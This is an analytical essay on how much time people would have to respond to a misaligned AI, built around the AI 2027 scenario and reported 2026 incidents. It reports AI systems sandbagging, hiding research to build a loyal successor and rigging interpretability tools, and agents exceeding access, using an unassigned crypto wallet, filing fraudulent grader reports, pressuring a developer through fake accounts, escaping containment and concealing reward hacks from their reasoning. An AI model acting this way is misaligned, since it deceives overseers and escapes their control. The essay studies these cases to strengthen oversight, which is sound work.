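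The calculation also assumes that the company gets no more computing power for training during the takeoff. Real companies are still building data centres, which would shorten the window.

### Where the forecasts stand

For most of the year after AI 2027 came out, the forecasts moved later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier models had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how far AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's figures for 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*) and found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%. At 65% of the story's pace throughout, a three-month window would last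 about four and a half months, and the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Also in February, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, published a model that forecast a longer wait. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 adjustable quantities, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. METR's median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032.

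The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using it. By August, the team's forecasts had moved slightly earlier still, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The team had also found what it considered a better way to make them, which was to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies and project that forward.

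The largest change came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

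Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out what this meant for the AI Futures Project's forecasts. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Taking 80% of a doubling multiplicatively (2 to the power of 0.8) gives a speed-up due to AI of about 1.7 times. This figure covers AI progress overall, so the research multiplier, which covers only algorithms, would be higher. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up puts reality five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

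All the forecasters on the team now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods give a range of dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

- Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
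- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the team's main model that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

The METR assessment was the biggest reason for the change, so the new forecasts share its weaknesses. It covers only one company. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The range is also wide. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration across the whole range, its contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4. The absence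 of bottlenecks at a speed-up of 2 is weak evidence about whether a shortage of chips will hold back research at 25 or 250.

METR's other November report bears more directly on research taste. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's estimates of time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In the original estimates, that length doubled every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than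 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing a useful test is much like choosing a useful experiment. The evidence from 2026 therefore gives much stronger support to the early part of the takeoff calculation, in which AI takes over coding and makes research a few times faster, than to the later multipliers that shrink the window to a few months. It is still unclear how far progress on tasks that a program can check will carry over to work that is harder to score.

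Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project have also changed their minds. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could come within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remain sceptical.

These forecasts are about when the takeoff starts, while the response window depends on how long it lasts. But the two are connected. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that if the superhuman coder came later than in their story, they would expect the later steps to take longer too, because the delay would suggest that every step was harder than they had thought. By the same reasoning, evidence that AI is ahead of schedule is some evidence for a short window.

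Lifland and colleagues estimate a speed-up of 1.7 for November 2026. At that rate, a company that spent two weeks debating would give up about three and a half weeks of ordinary progress. If it found signs of deception in its AI then, it would have far more time to investigate than OpenBrain does. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027 with the multiplier of 25 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect, the company would give up almost a year of algorithmic progress during the same debate.

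## How the misalignment is discovered and how strong the evidence is

People argue for longer when the evidence is weak, and when AI research moves this fast, the delay leaves them less time to respond. In AI 2027, the evidence against Agent-4 is weak when the Oversight Committee has to vote, and it becomes strong later in only one of the two endings.

### Before and after the vote

By the end of September 2027, OpenBrain has two kinds of evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. One comes from a test for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, which would normally make them slightly worse. On some alignment tasks (research into giving AIs the goals their developers intend), the noisy copies do better, as one would expect if Agent-4 had been trying to spoil the work and the noise disrupted its efforts.

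The other kind of evidence comes from interpretability probes, tools that estimate what a neural network is processing from its internal activity. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare them loosely to EEG scans of the brain. The probes indicate that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover. Some of this is part of its job, because alignment research is largely about those subjects, but the probes also detect such thoughts when it is working on something unrelated.

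Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation. AI researchers are used to small changes that help for no known reason, and a probe might respond to something that merely resembles deception. Agent-4 has neither tried to escape nor attacked anyone. The safety team argues that the signs form a pattern, while the less worried researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive.

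In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory its copies use to communicate, so they have to message each other in English. Weaker AIs can read all of these messages, and the researchers use the lies they find to train a lie detector. OpenBrain already had lie detectors but had ignored them because they raised so many false alarms. The company also brings in several dozen outside specialists, which gives it five times as much expertise as before.

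The researchers then take saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and question each one in isolation about its earlier research. Every version claims that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. The researchers know the field well enough to press for details, and the versions give contradictory answers. With help from the new lie detector, the team works out that Agent-4 had mostly solved the problem of reading a neural network's inner workings, and had hidden the solution so that it could build a successor loyal to itself.

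Contradictions alone would not prove this, because today's language models often give different answers to the same question without intending to deceive. The case in the story is stronger because the researchers learn what Agent-4 was hiding and find that people can understand it after all. Agent-4 had made a false claim about its own work, which it had an obvious motive to make.

The evidence is the same in both endings of AI 2027 until the committee votes. In one ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 based on circumstantial evidence, and the restrictions lead to proof of misalignment. In the other, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and retrains Agent-4 a little, after which the warning signs disappear and OpenBrain never finds proof. Agent-5 later builds an interpretability tool rigged to show that its thoughts are harmless.

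A committee that waits for proof before restricting the AI would therefore wait forever. Courts handle a similar problem by requiring different amounts of evidence for different steps. Police need much less evidence to search a house than a jury needs to convict its owner. Locking the memory and questioning isolated copies is more like a search. It slows OpenBrain down somewhat, but the company can reverse it if Agent-4 turns out to be honest.

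### How much several weak signs add up to

The safety team's argument depends on combining signs that are individually weak. Under Bayes' rule, the initial odds that the AI is deceptive are multiplied, for each sign, by how many times more likely that sign is if the AI is deceptive than if it is honest.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose officials start with a 10% chance that Agent-4 is deceiving them, or odds of 1 to 9. Three anomalies then turn up. A deceptive AI would produce each one 80% of the time and an honest AI 20% of the time, so each anomaly multiplies the odds by 4.

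1. After one anomaly the odds are 4 to 9, or a 31% chance of deception.
2. After two they are 16 to 9, or 64%.
3. After three they are 64 to 9, or 88%.

Anybody could reasonably dismiss one of these anomalies, but together they raise the chance from 10% to 88%.

This multiplication assumes that the anomalies are independent, meaning that an honest AI would produce all three only by coincidence. They might instead share one innocent cause. Agent-4 has a new design, for example, and monitoring tools built for older models might misread it in every test. Let c be the chance of a fault that would produce all three anomalies whether or not the AI is honest. Then:

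- The chance of seeing all three from a deceptive AI is c + (1 − c) × 0.8³.
- The chance of seeing all three from an honest AI is c + (1 − c) × 0.2³.

| Chance of a shared fault | How much likelier the three anomalies are with a deceptive AI | Chance of deception, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 times | 88% |
| 1% | 29 times | 76% |
| 10% | 5.2 times | 37% |
| 30% | 2.2 times | 19% |

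An honest AI would produce all three anomalies by coincidence less than 1% of the time, so even a 1% chance of a shared fault more than doubles the chance of an innocent explanation.

If the tools have a 10% chance of being faulty, a fourth anomaly from them would lower the estimate slightly, from 37% to 34%, because faulty tools are even more likely than a deceptive AI to produce an unbroken run of alarms. OpenBrain would learn more by checking the tools. If engineers ruled out a fault, the estimate would return to 88% without any new discovery about Agent-4. Questioning isolated copies would also help, because it does not rely on the same tools. If contradictory stories were 20 times more likely from a deceptive AI than from an honest one, they would raise the estimate from 37% to 92%.

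The starting estimate matters just as much. Given the same three anomalies and the same 10% chance of a fault, someone who began at 1% would end at 5%, while someone who began at 50% would end at 84%. Karnofsky cited estimates of AI risk that differ by even more. Committee members could agree about every test result and still disagree about Agent-4, and spending longer on the same results would not resolve the disagreement.

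The strength of the evidence also depends on how many tests OpenBrain ran. If Agent-3 runs 1,000 tests on an honest AI and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about ten will look suspicious. A memo that describes only those ten would be alarming but nearly worthless as evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not mention how many tests found nothing suspicious, which is one of the first things a sceptical official should ask.

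### Whether anyone would catch it

Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that they think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4, given how capable it is by then. They don't know how much effort or expertise the leading company would put into looking for misalignment. They are also unsure how much a misaligned AI would need to hold back on tasks or lie about its research to make its successor loyal to itself. Agent-4 does some of both in the story, but perhaps it would not have to do much of either.

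The crisis in October 2027 is a fairly fortunate case, because people at least find out that they have a decision to make. In a less fortunate case, there would be no memo and no vote, and OpenBrain would build Agent-5 without knowing about the misalignment. Even if an AI had passed a test for deception, that would not be very reassuring. Suppose the test catches a deceptive AI 30% of the time and wrongly accuses an honest one 5% of the time. If we initially think there is a 10% chance that the AI is deceptive, a pass lowers that chance only to about 8%.

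Three other features of the story make discovery harder:

- Even Agent-3 cannot read Agent-4's reasoning, so investigators have to rely on probes and indirect tests.
- The monitors are weaker than the AI they monitor. Copies of Agent-3 check every line of code, but Agent-4 is much smarter and knows what looks good to them. Cost is a limit too. If OpenBrain spends 1% of its computing power on monitors that cost a tenth as much to run as Agent-4, they can examine only a tenth of its processing.
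- Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity. Investigators depend on records and alerts from computers that their suspect protects, so they cannot be sure that the evidence is complete.

OpenBrain chose all three arrangements because each sped up its work or protected it from Chinese spies. A company that kept its AI's reasoning readable and didn't let that AI run its security would have better evidence at the same level of capability, though it might be slower.

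Monitors can also look for the wrong thing. In one run of the AI Futures game, the companies tested mainly for flagrant misconduct and missed an AI that was quietly seeking power.

### What companies found in 2026

Agent-4 behaves almost perfectly while it pursues a hidden plan. The AI agents that caused alarm in 2026 mostly broke rules in ways that left obvious traces, often just to finish a task.

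In July, OpenAI said that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It then set up a public page for such incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 by mid-October. The earliest was from January, and most were from May or June. In one that OpenAI marked as critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and used the money to complete a task. In their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, both models questioned whether they should be doing this, but they went ahead.

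These models were misaligned, but they wrote down their doubts where their developers could read them, so it is hard to call them adversarially misaligned. The most recent of the 19 incidents, from 6 October, is closer to the scenario, because a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. Overall, OpenAI had evidence of many unauthorised acts in 2026 but few signs of a long-term plan behind them, whereas OpenBrain in AI 2027 has signs of a hidden intention but no harmful act.

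OpenAI discovered in September that the model had used the cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, at least nine weeks earlier. In the race ending, a delay that long would use up most of the time available to respond. An investigation could start that late only because AI was still improving much more slowly than in the story.

Anthropic also had trouble finding incidents involving its own models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of them. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious. At this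 scale, even a monitor that wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in a million would raise about 480 false alarms alongside the four real incidents.

In *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI gives its customers a similar warning about its own product. A flag means that somebody should review what the agent did, but it does not establish that the agent disobeyed. The monitor can also miss real problems.

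ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and on tasks so hard, or even impossible, that the agents cheated. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. This is very similar to the shared fault in the worked example. Because the four incidents share a cause, they are much weaker evidence about Claude's goals than four independent incidents would be.

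However, a configuration error explains only how an agent could misbehave, not why it did. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks there is reason to believe that OpenAI's training had rewarded successful cheating, as in Karnofsky's example of the faked data. If Bengio is right, the incidents still share a cause, but not a benign one. OpenAI's report on the hospital data gives this explanation some support, since the automated grader did not consistently flag what the model had done and marked some of its responses correct and others incorrect.

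In AI 2027, OpenBrain has agreed to share models with Britain's AI institute before deployment, but it takes this to mean public deployment only, so the institute knows nothing about the systems OpenBrain uses internally. In reality, outside testers found some of the evidence themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

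According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about why newer models behaved better, which could be because of better training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. If two expert organisations cannot settle this with full transcripts and several weeks, a committee with less time to assess a more capable AI would probably do worse.

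### The evidence that an AI is safe

When developers lack proof that a model is dangerous, they have to judge how strong their evidence is that it is safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their instructions as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's *Risk Report* from the following summer (Anthropic, 2026) rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", one step higher.

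Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

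The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Even so, their reasoning is a problem for any company that hopes to build something like Agent-4. A model that is safe because it is too weak to do much harm becomes less safe as it grows more capable, even if its goals stay the same. The argument would no longer hold by the time it was most needed, and OpenBrain would have to rely on alignment training and monitoring, in which the reviewers had the least confidence.

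A second review suggests that outsiders may not learn that a company has passed a threshold until well afterwards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by that date, nearly four months before the review was published.

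### Reasoning that people can still read

Real investigators' greatest advantage in 2026 was being able to read much of the models' reasoning. OpenAI could see a model's reasoning about whether it was allowed to use the wallet. OpenBrain has no comparable access to Agent-4's reasoning, and in the slowdown ending it has to build a less capable model, Safer-1, to regain that access.

This advantage appears to be shrinking. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought can reveal about possible misbehaviour. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that future models may learn to omit or hide things in their written reasoning.

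Google measured one way in which this can happen. Dragan and Popa discuss it in a company post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report on the model. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut that the developers did not intend) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the course of the run:

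- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model's hacks were still mentioned there about as often as before, so the pressure probably caused the omissions. If hacks became more common at the same rate as the suspicious features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to about 46. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved.

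OpenBrain makes the same mistake in the race ending, when it retrains Agent-4 until the warning signs go away. Google's result can happen without the model having a secret plan, because training rewards reasoning that looks clean. The result comes from one small run, and by the end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning was still useful. Google now avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning, but that rule is easy to break by accident. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the blog thezvi, lists among Anthropic's lapses that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

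### Whether early evidence raises the alarm or dulls it

Evidence of misalignment has come earlier and in smaller pieces than Kokotajlo and colleagues supposed. In their scenario, OpenBrain's researchers write their memo when AIs already do almost all of the company's research. The incidents of 2026 happened when AI was speeding up research only modestly, and the public heard about many of them within months.

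Companies have already acted on evidence of misalignment that was far from conclusive. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger run on hold while it added safeguards. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic also slowed some of its training. A two-week pause hurts these companies far less than it would hurt OpenBrain, so they can investigate weak evidence now but may not be able to later.

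But people also get used to incidents. OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose this at first because the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Outside researchers made it public in September after rebuilding the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. "We have become numb to all this," Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi about another set of OpenAI's problems. He argued that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment gets in the way of using them.

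Some of this numbness is reasonable. A twentieth incident with the same cause as the first nineteen adds little evidence about a model's goals. But frequent misbehaviour by ordinary models also makes a dangerous one harder to recognise. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a deceptive AI has an 80% chance of causing a serious incident in a given year. If only 2% of ordinary models would cause one, an incident raises the probability that a model is deceptive from 10% to 82%. If 20% of ordinary models would, it raises that probability only to 31%. Fixing the ordinary faults would therefore make the remaining incidents more informative, as long as developers fix the behaviour itself and don't just train the model to stop mentioning it.

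Counting incidents is not a good substitute for investigating them. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation, found 698 incidents related to scheming in transcripts shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and that incidents rose nearly fivefold over the period. Much of that rise could come from more people using AI agents and posting the strangest results. Cotra argues that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that the model learned during training to do well on it.

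OpenAI has since promised a framework for disclosing incidents, but it is voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. So the company that built the AI still decides whether to disclose most incidents.

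## Who decides, and how long a decision takes

The OpenBrain alignment researchers who find the evidence against Agent-4 can write memos and argue in meetings, but only the company's leaders can take Agent-4 out of use. By October 2027, the leaders share that decision with the government.

### From the memo to the committee

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the safety team wants OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design a replacement that people can understand, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and they fear that pausing unilaterally would let China take over. Agent-4 keeps working while they hesitate, so delaying has the same effect as deciding to continue.

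Then a whistleblower leaks the memo. Besides the misalignment, the newspaper story describes tests in which Agent-4 showed an extreme ability to help with biological weapons, to persuade people and to automate most white-collar jobs. Congress sends subpoenas to OpenBrain's executives, its alignment researchers and administration officials. Allied governments realise that the United States has been showing them only outdated models, and European leaders call for a pause. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem.

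By this point the White House worries that the AI is misaligned, that a private company is becoming too powerful, and that people are losing their jobs. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with somebody it trusts, but backs off when employees protest. Instead, it expands its contract with the company to create the Oversight Committee, made up of several officials and the company's leaders. The committee can start work almost immediately because a contract needs no new law, but this arrangement also gives votes to the executives whose judgment is in question.

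The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it seriously risks an AI takeover. Their colleagues reply that slowing down on inconclusive evidence would give up the American lead. The United States could protect that lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with a physical attack, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, and both ideas seem extreme.

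The chief executive, who only pretends to be neutral, proposes a compromise: OpenBrain will give Agent-4 more safety training, monitor it better and carry on at almost full speed. A divided committee might well like this because each side gets something, but OpenBrain's experiments suggest that the extra training would not help. Its alignment team has studied model organisms, which are AIs that researchers deliberately give a flaw. According to an appendix to the scenario, these experiments produced reasonably clear evidence that if OpenBrain's models were adversarially misaligned, they would stay that way through training and the company would be unable to tell.

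This means that more training cannot reassure anyone who suspects Agent-4 is misaligned, though it doesn't show that they are right. The compromise therefore depends on the monitoring. The less worried staff argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm inside secure data centres with Agent-3 watching it. OpenBrain could test that claim more easily than it could test Agent-4's goals, for example by having a trusted team try to get harmful code past Agent-3. If Agent-3 missed the code, the claim would be hard to defend. Catching it would prove little, because human testers would be weaker opponents than Agent-4.

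From the summer, OpenBrain's leaders also rely increasingly on an AI, Agent-3, for strategic decisions, including how to manage the company's relationship with the government. Agent-3 has a good record on short-term questions, but its tendency to flatter makes it least reliable when the answer is hard to check, as it is for whether to keep using Agent-4.

### A vote that goes both ways

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, though its members have seen the same evidence in both. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the slowdown to immense public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment.

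However, the leak, the subpoenas and the public anger all come before the story splits, so the committee faces the same pressure and has heard the same warnings in both endings. These can't explain why the endings differ. The authors chose the difference, and a close vote gave them a place to split the story. In another appendix, though, they call slowing down a better choice than racing.

The story is therefore weak evidence that publicity makes companies slow down. Somebody could explore that idea by writing a version in which nobody leaks the memo. In that version, the committee might not exist, and OpenBrain's leaders might keep hesitating on their own. The leak may matter more because it brings new people into the decision than because it frightens the people already making it.

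To turn one result into the other, two of the ten members have to change sides. If only one did, the vote would be 5–5, and the story gives no rule for a tie. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 50% chance of voting to slow down:

- If slowing down requires six votes, the committee slows down 38% of the time.
- If a tie is enough, it slows down 62% of the time.

Without the tie rule, the safety team would have to raise every member's chance of voting to slow down from 50% to 60% to get about the same improvement. Real members would influence each other and vote in blocs, so the true figures would differ, but the default would still determine the outcome of a tie.

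Who sits on the committee also matters, because people with a stake in continuing may ask for more proof. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's leaders shut Agent-4 down only after they have strong evidence against it. A footnote says this evidence would be "far more than enough" for most people. A committee with more outsiders might have acted earlier on the same facts.

A vote to continue is also hard to revisit. In the race ending, the company ignores the safety team's repeated urgent memos. When the committee later considers giving Agent-5 more freedom, its members have already decided that things are probably fine, and nothing bad seems to have happened since. If they had approved Agent-4 for only two weeks at a time, OpenBrain would have had to make its case again before moving on to Agent-5.

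Both endings assume that institutions can move very fast. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends October training a less capable replacement for Agent-4. That leaves about a month for the leak, the new contract, the briefings, the vote, the vetting of several dozen outside researchers, and the questioning and shutdown of Agent-4. Governments sometimes act that quickly in an emergency, but vetting dozens of people for secret work normally takes much longer, and at the story's research speed each extra week would lose about a year of algorithmic progress.

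### RAND's game about a rogue AI

Officials in AI 2027 know which AI they are arguing about, while those in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise begin without knowing that an AI is involved.

Smith and colleagues ran the game four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with a different group of 11 to 14 people each time. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each session took two hours and had two turns.

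In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anybody's control carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide, and have started to take over factories. The agents' motives are unknown.

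In all four runs, the players first wanted to know who had done it, because their preferred response depended on the answer:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

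The players considered these responses incompatible. If the attacker turned out to be an AI, mobilising against China would have antagonised the country whose help the United States needed most. The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said uncertainty about this would push them towards more aggressive action.

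The players then found that they lacked many practical details, including which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut down only the riskiest ones, and how much a shutdown would damage the economy. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors to decide what to protect. A targeted shutdown would require the government to know which machines were in use and to work with the companies that made them, including some abroad. In the second turn, the players also wanted to understand the AI's motives and how to communicate with it.

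The players also wanted but did not have plans for shutting down vulnerable infrastructure safely, cooperating quickly with other countries, and deciding what force to use against an AI. They thought that a back channel to China about rogue AI should exist before a crisis. Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public, and in both, players disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that the AI might control. Although AI had caused the disaster, at least some players in every run wanted a plan for continuing to develop AI during the attack, because they expected to need it for defence.

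The game begins after people have lost control, so it can't show whether officials would have stopped the AI earlier. It also doesn't measure how long officials would take to identify the attacker, because the designers set the interval at one week and then told the players the answer. But attribution would matter in AI 2027 too. Chinese agents steal one of OpenBrain's models before Agent-4 arrives. If Agent-4 tampered with a computer system, officials could easily suspect China first, and they would have to rely partly on security records that Agent-4 helps to keep.

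The players also wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly. Many pointed out that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies, so the government might need a partnership with those companies. That would work well when a company had nothing to hide, but in AI 2027, the officials on the Oversight Committee have to judge Agent-4 with the help of a company that wants to keep using it.

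### If a company caught its AI trying to escape

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that even catching an AI in the act might not persuade its developer to stop using it. In his example, AIs do almost all of a company's research, and the company catches them installing a backdoor in the servers they run on, which would let them work unmonitored, and stops them in time. Some employees would want to stop using the AIs immediately. Others would say that AIs do strange things all the time, that these had perhaps misunderstood their task, that engineers could block the method they had used, and that rivals were close behind. Shlegeris thought the company might well patch the hole and turn the AIs back on.

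An escape attempt would be much stronger evidence than the odd test results and probe readings in OpenBrain's memo. If Shlegeris is right, the vote to slow down is the more surprising of the two outcomes in AI 2027.

In the discussion that followed, one worry was that catching attempts early could weaken the response. If developers fix each problem while it is small, there may never be an incident alarming enough to change policy. One participant cited Sydney, the persona of an early Microsoft chatbot, which frightened some people outside the AI companies and attracted others who wanted to help it escape. The opposing view was that it would be surprising if the best way to get a strong response were to stop looking, let AIs succeed at sabotage or escape, and hope that the public reaction outweighed the harm. That is a good reason to keep looking, but it doesn't settle how a company will respond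 to the problems it finds.

A company can leave less room for such arguments by deciding how it will respond to an alarm before anyone knows which project the alarm will interrupt.

### How quickly OpenAI stopped its models in 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. Under a rule adopted in August 2026, the company expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas in AI 2027 the safety team has to persuade everyone else that something is wrong.

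On 20 September, during a training task that involved searching for information, an OpenAI agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person started to review the case three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours.

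If this was a top-priority alert, the August rule would have stopped the job in under an hour. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed, which may explain some of the delay.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. It works whether or not researchers have built a stop function into their own programs, and it cuts off the output if Control Room itself breaks down. But the 35 seconds start when somebody decides to intervene, so they don't include the time people spend noticing a problem and arguing about it. Control Room could have ended the September incident in about 20 minutes if a technical fault caused most of the delay, but it would have saved very little time if people spent most of the delay deciding what to do.

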